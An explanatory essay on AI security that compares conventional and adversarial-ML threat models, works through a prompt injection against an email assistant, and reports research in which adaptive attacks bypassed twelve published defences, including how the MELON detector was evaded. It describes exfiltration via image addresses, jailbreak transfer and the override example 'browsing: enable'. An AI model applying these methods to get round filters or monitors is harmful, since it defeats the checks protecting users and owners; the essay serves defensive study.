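# Who knows more in AI security: the attackers' information advantage and the shortage of people who know both threat models

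## The two threat models and what a tester must know of each

AI security is the protection of systems that contain machine-learning models from people who want to steal from them, mislead them or turn them against their own users. A machine-learning model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns learned from data during training, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. These systems also contain ordinary software, including logins, databases, network connections and, increasingly, tools that let the model send messages or change files. Protecting them therefore requires knowledge of both conventional computer security and adversarial machine learning, which is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Practitioners often say that attackers know more than defenders in this field,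 and that few defenders have learned both subjects.

Both subjects start from a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and can reach, and what the owner must protect. The threat model determines what a test covers. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares choosing one to a bank hiring testers to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could trick the staff at the counter, it gives them personnel files. Testers with the wrong tools may leave the bank believing it is safer than it is.

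Suppose a company's staff use an email assistant in which a language model summarizes each incoming message. The attacker is a stranger who wants the company's private files but can only send it email. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model. The model follows them, and because the assistant's account can open the company's files and send mail, it sends the files to the attacker.

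### What each threat model covers

The conventional threat model concerns flaws in code, networks, identities, permissions and configuration. Security people classify the possible harms as losses of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone alters data or makes the system do the wrong thing) or availability (the system slows down or stops). A standard example of a flaw in code is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web form pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a visitor who types a piece of SQL may be able to read or change the whole database. Permissions can be flawed even when the code is sound. For example, an account that needs only one folder may be able to open every folder, and this can go unnoticed for years.

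The AI-specific threat model concerns attacks on what a model has learned or on how it treats its inputs. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, sorts these attacks under the same three headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the methods are new. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which the model learns. Lohn describes an attacker who first releases harmless programs that resemble a planned piece of malware, so that an antivirus model learns to treat such programs as safe. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a trained model. Lohn changed a photograph of a university building so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it a castle with 85.8% confidence then labelled it a triceratops with 99.9%. Data extraction and related attacks require only querying the model and recording its outputs.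 With enough outputs, an attacker can build a close copy of the model or infer whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

Language models made two more attacks prominent, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, added misuse as a fourth attacker goal to cover such attacks. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material a model reads, and the text makes the model act against its user's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because in what they call direct prompt injection the attacker is the user. The email case is a prompt injection, and its victim is the employee whose assistant reads the message.

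Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks on the model and leave break-ins through the surrounding platform to conventional security, although they say that many AI systems are open to both.

### A finding is a rate

A conventional tester who finds a request that breaks a web form can usually break the form again by resending it. A language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same planted message can fail on one try and work on the next. The tester's finding is therefore a success rate. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a message works 1 time in 100, an attacker who sends it to each of a hundred employees has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

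By the same arithmetic, a tester who tries that message twenty times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work, and may well wrongly report that the system is not vulnerable.

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | over 99.9% | 34 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. Sending an identical message to a model with its randomness switched off should produce the same response every time, while an attacker who rewrites the message after each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

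The 8.5% and 0.5% figures come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

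These percentages are attack success rates, which are hard to interpret without knowing what they are a share of. A supplier and a critic can truthfully quote very different rates for the same product. The competition produced 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2%. But participants asked the judges to score only the 67,634 attempts they thought promising, and the success rate among those was 12.8%. CSET uses the term differently, to mean the proportion of test cases that a system fails.

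The competition's rates also don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Unlike a stranger sending an email, participants saw the conversation their text would enter and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The models tested date from late 2025, and the organisers have since run further rounds, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

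### The flaw lies in learned behaviour

Most conventional flaws come from a specific mistake. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a programmer who forgot to clean up input data and an administrator who set an access control wrongly. Someone can find the faulty line or setting, explain it and correct it. A model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour depends on up to hundreds of billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and researchers can so far explain only parts of how those numbers produce an answer.

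Prompt injection shows the difference well because it looks so much like SQL injection. In both, the system treats data as an instruction. A database has a boundary between the two, which a programmer can enforce with a parameterised query that puts the visitor's text in a slot the database never executes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such boundary. The model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. He wrote the piece in December 2025 because he had noticed that many colleagues with a background in web security assumed the two problems were alike.

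A tester has to provoke the flaw, because nobody can find it by inspecting the model. A useful report gives the model version, its settings, the wordings tried and the number of runs for each. The report also goes out of date, because further training can change a model's response to a message that nobody intended to affect, whereas a conventional fix stays in place until someone changes the code around it.

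### Many flaws have no complete fix

Lohn wrote in 2020 that fixing a weakness in a model was more like fixing one in hardware than patching software, and much of the later literature agrees. David C thinks it very possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and he warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can keep rephrasing. Vassilev and colleagues give a more general reason. Modern cryptography often rests on proofs of security under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

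The difference between conventional and model security is in the share of flaws that can be fixed. Sinha and colleagues note that conventional security has lived for years with flaws it cannot patch, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in processors, and the insecure protocol that large networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. The industry blocks the exploits it knows, makes new ones harder to develop and adds further layers of defence. Models also have some provable protections. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique for training on sensitive data, puts a provable limit on what an attacker can learn about any one record, though it usually makes the model less accurate. Still, a conventional tester expects to see most findings fixed, whereas a tester of models has to recommend ways of living with many of them. For the email assistant, that means asking what the model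 could do when the planted message works.

### Kinds of test and kinds of access

A penetration test is a search, within an agreed scope and time, for weaknesses that the tester can show to be exploitable. A red team also attacks with the owner's permission, but it imitates a particular adversary and uses whatever route that adversary would use. Cyber red teams come from conventional security. AI red teams are more recent, and the term covers anything from a planned simulation to casual attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. A benchmark, which involves no adversary, runs a fixed list of known attacks (a static test set) and reports the share that succeed. It is cheap, repeatable and good for comparing versions, but it cannot include attacks invented after its last update or respond to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against a particular defence, and it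 usually takes a person, or at least a program that searches for attacks.

Testers also differ in what they may see. White-box access shows a model's internals, such as its structure and learned parameters, while black-box access shows only inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between grey-box, and say that testers assume a fully informed attacker to learn how a system fares in the worst case. Conventional testers use the same terms to describe access to source code, which can be misleading. A tester can find a mistake by reading source code, but a model's internals mostly let a tester calculate which change to an input will change the output most. This produces attacks without explaining why they work. Attacks computed on an openly published model sometimes also work on a closed one. The stranger in the email case has less than ordinary black-box access, because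 the summary appears only on an employee's screen.

### Two testers and one email

Suppose the company hires a conventional tester who knows nothing of the AI-specific threat model. The tester examines the login, the mail server and the code that connects the model to the mailbox. The most valuable finding is that the assistant's account can open shared files and send messages, though writing summaries requires neither. But the tester sees no way for an outsider to use those rights, because the outsider has no password and the code that handles incoming mail has no bug. The tester therefore reports the excess rights as poor practice, of medium severity. If the tester does think of planting an instruction, someone used to web security would probably try it once or twice, see it fail and move on.

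A machine-learning specialist with no training in conventional security starts by testing the model. The specialist runs hundreds of variants of a planted message, finds that the model follows them 1 time in 100, and recommends further training or a filter. But the tests run in a laboratory with imitation tools, and nobody asks what the real account can reach. The specialist can therefore report how often the assistant fails without knowing how much harm a failure would do to the company.

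These are pure types, and real testers overlap, although published accounts of the two sorts of red team divide along much the same line.

The theft needs both flaws. If the model never followed planted text, the stranger could not use the account's rights. Those rights would still be a flaw, because a model can also misuse a tool by mistake. For that reason, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, treats surplus functions, permissions and autonomy as a vulnerability whatever triggers the misuse. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes almost this exact case. If instead the account could only read incoming mail, a successful injection might still do harm by producing a false summary, but the files would stay where they were.

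Taking away the assistant's right to open files is a better repair than training it further. Training that cut the success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would leave the stranger with the same 63% chance after a thousand emails, while removing the right stops the theft of files at any success rate. OWASP recommends a connector that can only read mail, a read-only permission on the mailbox and a person who approves each outgoing message. David C passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Since the stranger may not open the company's files, the assistant should not be able to open them while it is reading the stranger's email.

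All of these are conventional measures. A conventional tester who learned just one new fact, that any text the model reads may become a command, would catch the worst of this case but not everything. Vassilev and colleagues mention attacks that leak data through the display of images. The model writes an image address with private text inside it, and the program displaying the message sends that text to the attacker's server when it fetches the picture. An assistant that has lost its send function but can still open files might leak them this way. To look for this, a tester has to treat the model's output as something an outsider may control and know what a mail program does with an image address.

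How much of the second subject a tester must know is therefore a separate question, and it bears only on the claim that too few defenders know both threat models. That claim compares the number of people who can do this work with the number employers need. The claim that attackers know more than defenders is about information asymmetry, where one side knows something relevant that the other does not. In the email case the asymmetry runs in both directions. The stranger knows what the email will say and when it will arrive, but has to guess what the company already knows, including what the account can reach, which filters are in place and what the logs record. A company could hire testers who know both subjects well and still not know what next week's email will contain. Another could know far more about its own system than any outsider and still be robbed, because the employee who knew about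 the permissions never spoke to the one who knew about the model.

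## The case that attackers know more than defenders

A company usually knows far more about its own AI system than a stranger does, so the claim that attackers know more is strongest when limited to the few facts that determine whether an attack succeeds. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed or cannot repair, and can choose what to send and when after seeing how the system behaves. Some of the reasons for this are long-standing in computer security, and others are specific to machine learning.

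### The defender commits first

A defender has to install a defence before an attack, and the attacker can study it before choosing an attack. Suppose the company in the email case can run only one of two filters on incoming mail, because each filter delays messages and holds back some genuine ones. The plain-text filter catches instructions written in ordinary English, the disguise filter catches instructions hidden in a code or another language, and the stranger can write either kind.

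| | Plain message | Disguised message |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text filter | stopped | gets through |
| Disguise filter | gets through | stopped |

If the stranger knows which filter the company runs, they send the kind of message it misses and always succeed. If the company knows which kind is coming, it installs the matching filter and the stranger never succeeds. If both sides choose by tossing a coin, the message gets through half the time. The filters and messages are the same in all three cases, and the only difference is what each side knows about the other's choice.

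The point holds for any list of defences and attacks. Write *L*(*d*, *a*) for the defender's loss when defence *d* meets attack *a*. Then:

min over *d* of [max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*)] ≥ max over *a* of [min over *d* of *L*(*d*, *a*)]

The defender commits first on the left and the attacker commits first on the right, and in each case the other player chooses the best reply. In the filter game, where the loss is 1 if a message gets through and 0 if it does not, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. For the proof, take any defence *d* and any attack *a*. The worst loss under *d* is at least *L*(*d*, *a*), which is at least the loss under the best reply to *a*. This holds for every pair, so it holds for the defender's best commitment paired with the attacker's best commitment.

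So moving second never hurts, but it doesn't help when one defence is best whatever the attacker does. Taking away the email assistant's right to open files is close to such a defence, because the stranger gains nothing by knowing about it. Choosing a defence at random also reduces the advantage of moving second. A stranger who knows that the company tosses a coin for each message, but not how the coin lands, gets through only half the time. But the stranger can write again, and after five messages the chance that at least one has got through is 97%.

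Defenders of AI systems find it hard to change a model once they have deployed it. Lohn argued in 2020 that attackers can generally move faster, since retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. He and his colleagues made many versions of the castle-to-triceratops attack in one afternoon, none longer than 20 lines of code. The problem is worse for a developer that publishes a model's learned parameters because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, it cannot repair the model after release and its adversaries have full white-box access.

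Security researchers have long built this order of moves into their tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. They argue that a defence should be judged by how it fares against an attacker who adapts to its design and has ample computing power. For example, developers once added an instruction such as "browsing: disable" to the text a model received, and attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable". Nasr and colleagues say that most tests of language-model defences still replay old attacks or run general-purpose ones unchanged. They bypassed 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each.

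According to a CSET study of cyber competition between states, adapting a model to resist one form of deception tends to leave it open to another, so a defender needs to know which form to expect. The study suggests that a state facing an imminent attack might do best to break into its adversary's networks to find out, then choose its defense accordingly.

### One flaw among a million

Another argument explains how an attacker with few resources can know of a flaw that a rich defender does not. The best-known version is in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. He imagines that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer,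 has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of friendly governments, and benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

After a year, Anderson writes, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000. But that is only a tenth of the million bugs, so Brian has a 10% chance of knowing the one Paddy found, and he loses the other 90% of the time.

The printed figures contain an error that favours Brian. If a million bugs each appear once in a billion hours, a tester finds about one bug per thousand hours. Paddy therefore finds one bug in his 1,000 hours, as Anderson says, but Brian finds about 10,000 in his 10 million hours, which gives him a 1% chance of knowing Paddy's bug. He would need roughly ten times as many hours to find the printed 100,000.

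Even with the generous figure, Brian's position gets worse as Paddy finds more bugs. If Brian knows a share *q* of all the bugs and Paddy has found *k* of them independently, the chance that Paddy knows at least one bug that Brian doesn't is 1 − *q*^*k*.

| Share of flaws the defender knows | Attacker has 1 find | 10 finds | 100 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
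| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Anderson adds that Brian will find Paddy's first bug within ten years, by which time Paddy will have nine more. If the yearly 10% chance compounds, Brian has a 65% chance of finding any given bug within ten years and about a 1.4% chance of finding all ten of Paddy's.

Anderson considered three ways defenders might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy could offset that with 100 helpers or a grey market for swapping bugs. Second, one repair might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a working application) might remove a whole class of memory errors. Third, designers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely. Anderson thought this unlikely for Windows, because it would make applications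 harder to write and the platform less attractive to developers.

The calculation makes two assumptions that need checking before anyone applies it to AI. The first is that people find bugs independently, so Brian is no more likely to know Paddy's bug than any other. If everyone instead found the easy bugs before the hard ones, the side that spent more hours searching would know every bug the other side knew, and Brian would win.

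With AI models, what the developer knows is only partly independent of what attackers find. Attackers copy jailbreaks posted online and run published attack programs, so a diligent developer already knows many of their finds. But partial overlap helps the developer little. Suppose half of an attacker's finds are common tricks that the developer is certain to know, and the developer knows 10% of the rest. The developer then has a 55% chance of knowing any given find, but only about a 0.25% chance of knowing all of ten finds. To have an even chance of knowing all ten, it would have to know 93% of what the attacker finds.

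The size of the defender's search also depends on what is counted. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on, attackers showed no sign of running out of successful wordings, which suggests a pool at least as daunting as Anderson's million. But many wordings are versions of the same trick. Sinha and colleagues propose recording each unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each particular attack as an instance of it. The defender's search looks much less hopeless if the aim is to know the classes rather than every wording.

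The assumption that defenders can repair what they find is weaker. Brian wins whenever he learns of a bug before Paddy does, since he can then have it fixed, but a developer may know that its model obeys planted text 1 time in 100 and still be unable to stop it. Training against one set of attacks may leave others open. In Lohn's example, a defence that protects an image classifier from attackers who limit the average change to each pixel may do nothing against attackers who limit the largest change. An attacker who uses a flaw that the developer knows about but can't fix may know no more than the developer does. Such flaws strengthen the case that attackers have an advantage, but make it less clear that the advantage comes from knowing more.

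The last of Anderson's three remedies is the most promising for AI, because limiting what the model's account may do keeps the security-critical part small. His economic objection also applies to AI, because suppliers sell email assistants largely on how much the assistants can do.

### What an attacker can learn from outside

Brian had the advantage of source code that people can read, which developers of AI models mostly lack. Like other testers, these developers mostly have to find a model's flaws by trying inputs, and customers can do that too.

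How quickly attackers learn depends on what each of the model's answers reveals. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box access that shows the attacker only the model's final text from black-box access that also shows the scores the model gave to possible next words. Those scores can show how close a failed attempt came to working. As a simplified example, suppose a successful message needs the right choice in six places, with ten options for each. An attacker who learns only whether the whole message worked may need up to a million tries. If a score rises each time one place is right, the attacker can settle the places one by one in at most 60 tries.

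Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, selects the best and updates the method for the next round. In Lohn's example from face recognition, the attacker starts with a random image, makes small changes, keeps those that make the model slightly more confident that it sees a certain person, and ends with a likeness of that person's face. He writes that for some attacks, a few hundred or a few thousand observations of a model's inputs and outputs can be enough to work out how it operates.

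Language is harder to search than images because changing one word can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. GCG, a widely used automated attack, makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a 20-token ending for a prompt, where tokens are words or parts of words. Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely do better than such programs through creative trial and error. A person can learn a good deal from the wording of a refusal, even without numerical scores.

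The stranger in the email case sees no replies, but if the assistant is on general sale, they can buy a subscription and practise on a private mailbox. Suppliers can limit the number of queries or make the answers less precise, though Lohn notes that a company that charges for each use has little incentive to restrict use. The attacker's advantage is smaller against systems that outsiders cannot buy. According to CSET's study of state competition, a deceptive attack requires knowing a specific flaw, which may be hard to find if the system is not widely exposed. An attacker might then have to break in while the system is still in development.

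Attackers can also practise on a model other than their target. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters, allow unlimited trials that don't appear in anyone else's logs. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which jailbreaks made on open models also worked on closed ones, and in which small models stood in for large ones. However, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds transfer to proprietary models unreliable and suggests that different models attend to different words. In its example, a request about building a bomb, the second model gave less weight to "bomb" than the first did and more to "build" (31% rather than 21%). An attack tuned to divert the first model's attention from particular words may therefore fail on the second.

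These results are compatible if transfer depends on how similar the two models are. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested this on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open-weight models, which ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. It measured similarity by giving both models 10,000 ordinary prompts and checking whether they grouped the same prompts together internally. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, while results for less similar pairs varied. An attacker therefore gains most when a supplier has built its product on a published model, because the attacker can practise on a near copy.

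Attackers who have practiced on other models have a list of candidate attacks to try against an unfamiliar closed model. Even if each is unlikely to work, a long list may well contain one that does, although attacks made by the same method probably tend to fail together. Defenders could also benefit from attacks that transfer between models. The safeguard paper investigates whether jailbreaks written for large models also affect small ones. If they do, defenders could use a small model to detect a jailbreak before the prompt reaches the large one.

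An organisation may not know everywhere it runs AI, since a supplier can add a language model to a familiar product in a routine update. The defender needs a complete list of these places, while an attacker needs to find only one. It is unclear how common this problem is, but a similar one exists in ordinary software. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* notes that many commercial products rely on open-source code and that few suppliers document it. When hackers exploited Log4j, a widely used logging tool, in 2021, government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected products.

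### Findings travel badly between defenders

Defenders could reduce the attackers' advantage by sharing what they find. If ten companies each independently found 10% of the flaws in a widely used model, together they would know about 65% of them. At Brian's pace, one company working alone would need ten years to find that many. Sharing is even more valuable because a jailbreak found in one company's model may well work on another's.

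Conventional security handles newly found flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier, allows time for a fix and then publishes. If several suppliers share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all. Suppliers publish policies stating which flaws they want to hear about, and many run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports.

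In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Vendors almost always accepted reports of familiar harms, such as one customer gaining access to another's data. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of those.

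Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and full mitigation may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded problems that it could not fix directly, and Meta excluded those that a tester could not consistently reproduce. The vendors' reporting processes were designed for flaws that can be reproduced and fixed, and do not handle flaws that lack both properties. Some vendors have opened separate channels for these reports, and the number of policies that address AI grew quickly between 2023 and August 2025, when the study's data end.

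Developers appear to share few of the flaw reports they receive. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and judged AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" its software counterpart. Many AI researchers did not know that the reporting channels existed. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and most identified the model only by name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the tester reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Eight of the 12 systems provided for coordination with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

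Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form that can send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases. It follows *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Longpre, in defining flaws broadly enough to include failures that involve no attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends something similar, a centre where a company such as Meta could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its models. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports through FLARE-AI, but nobody has yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

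A better form will not remove the reasons to keep quiet about flaws. Anderson described an American intelligence agency that has found a flaw in Windows. The agency could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret, spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese, and take credit for the results. AI developers face a similar commercial problem, since a company that warns its rivals puts effort into making their products safer.

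Outside researchers also run legal risks. Breaking into a system without permission is a crime in most countries, and a company's terms of use may forbid the very tests that would expose a flaw. Criminals ignore such terms, so the risk falls on people who would have reported what they found. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who demonstrate flaws. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. A safe-harbour clause, in which a company promises not to pursue researchers who follow its rules, gives more protection. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned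 AI and in 18% of those that didn't. In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI testing, but it protects researchers only where a company adopts it.

In the United States, sharing information about attacks that have already happened is, like disclosing flaws, mostly voluntary and unfinished. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) issued a playbook for companies willing to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government's AI Action Plan of the same year called for a dedicated centre through which companies would exchange intelligence on threats to AI. In February 2026, CISA's head of cybersecurity described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*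 (2026).

The law that shields companies from liability when they share data on cyber threats has become precarious. Congress passed it in 2015 for ten years, and it lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the law now expires on December 11, 2026, and the House has passed an extension to 2035, but the Senate has yet to debate its own version.

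Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the Treasury set up in 2026, depends on that law. Gold Eagle's announced purpose is to collect and patch software flaws that people have found with the help of AI, although it is billed as a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models seems to fall outside that purpose, and its finder still has to report it to each company in turn unless they use a service such as FLARE-AI.

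## What happens when attackers study the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bypassed 12 defences. In their developers' own tests, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. The researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks outside material so the model can tell it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to block jailbreaks. Three others (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks. Four more (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters, in which a separate model blocks text that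 looks like an attack. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the suspect text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection.

The researchers used four kinds of attack and for each defence chose the ones they thought most likely to work. The first uses white-box access to calculate which changes of wording will help. They tried it only against RPO and consider it unreliable for language models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes an attack, receives the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The third is a search program in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades the results, for up to 800 queries per case. The fourth relies on people, more than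 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers hid the model's name and did not tell them that a defence might be in place.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted text while doing simulated office and travel tasks. AgentDojo includes a static test set, so the researchers could compare known attacks with their search program, which they ran on 80 cases. In the table, the first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the row for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

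| Defence | Known attacks succeed | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
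| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% (2% as first reported) | 96% | 73% | – |

The known attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any of the defences or with none. A developer who relied on them would have concluded that the undefended model was safe, but the search program beat it in 75% of cases.

A static test can also make a defence look effective when the underlying model is what resists the attacks. Known attacks succeeded only 1% of the time against Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding Spotlighting lowered the success rate only from 30% to 28%.

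PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the search program still beat it in 71% of cases. Some of its resistance may come from blocking too much, since the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep their limited robustness if tuned to block fewer harmless messages.

The successful attacks took few queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median number needed for a first success was 13. MELON raised it to 20 and PIGuard to 46. The highest median in the experiment was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude failed searches, so they somewhat understate the effort.

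The researchers tested the remaining four defences on other benchmarks. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the search program's attempts. The program kept adjusting disguises and pretexts that were already in the literature or on the internet. Its advantage over the static test set therefore came from finding which familiar approach worked on this target.

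### What MELON's secret was worth

The researchers attacked MELON both with and without knowledge of how it works, so we can estimate how much that knowledge helped. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from planted text, because the user's request was absent from the second run. MELON then flags the text as an attack. The scheme assumes that the attacker does not know about the second request.

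On Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, known attacks got past MELON in 23% of cases. The search program reached 76% with no information about MELON, because trial and error turned up messages that took effect only in the first run. Full knowledge of the defence raised the rate to 95%, a gain of 19 percentage points, compared with 53 from trial and error.

With no defence, the search program succeeded on this model every time. MELON therefore stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 5% when the attacker did, so about four-fifths of its protection depended on secrecy. MELON's developers had published a paper explaining it, so a real attacker could have learned how it worked.

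The estimate is rough because it comes from one model and about 80 cases, few enough that chance alone could move the 19-point gap by about ten points either way. The search program's results also vary a good deal from run to run. The attacker who knew nothing about MELON could still see how the defended system responded, so the experiment does not measure how MELON would do against an attacker who gets no feedback.

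### People against the search program

The search program and the human competitors attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The program succeeded in 20 of them (69%), while the competitors collectively succeeded in all 29.

The collective score favours the people because it counts a scenario as beaten if any of them beat it. Hundreds of people might try a scenario, while the program had one run. If 200 people tried independently, each with only a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 98%. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the program would probably also have done much better with several independent runs.

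Individual people did about as well as the program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best beat 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Even this comparison is uneven, since the participants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Success rates per submission are misleading in the other direction, because beginners and people who resubmit the same text bring them down. Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates can even make a defence look harmful. Submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 24% of the time with PromptGuard and 9% of the time without it.

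The collective score is still the relevant one for a product sold to the public, because many people will attack it and only one needs to succeed. An employer choosing between one human tester and one program would learn more from the individual scores.

### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not study how hard it was. They gave the attackers ample computing power. Against the filters, they also gave the search program each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, neither of which the stranger in the email case would see. The tasks were simulated, so nobody was watching for repeated failures and blocking the sender, as a company's security staff might.

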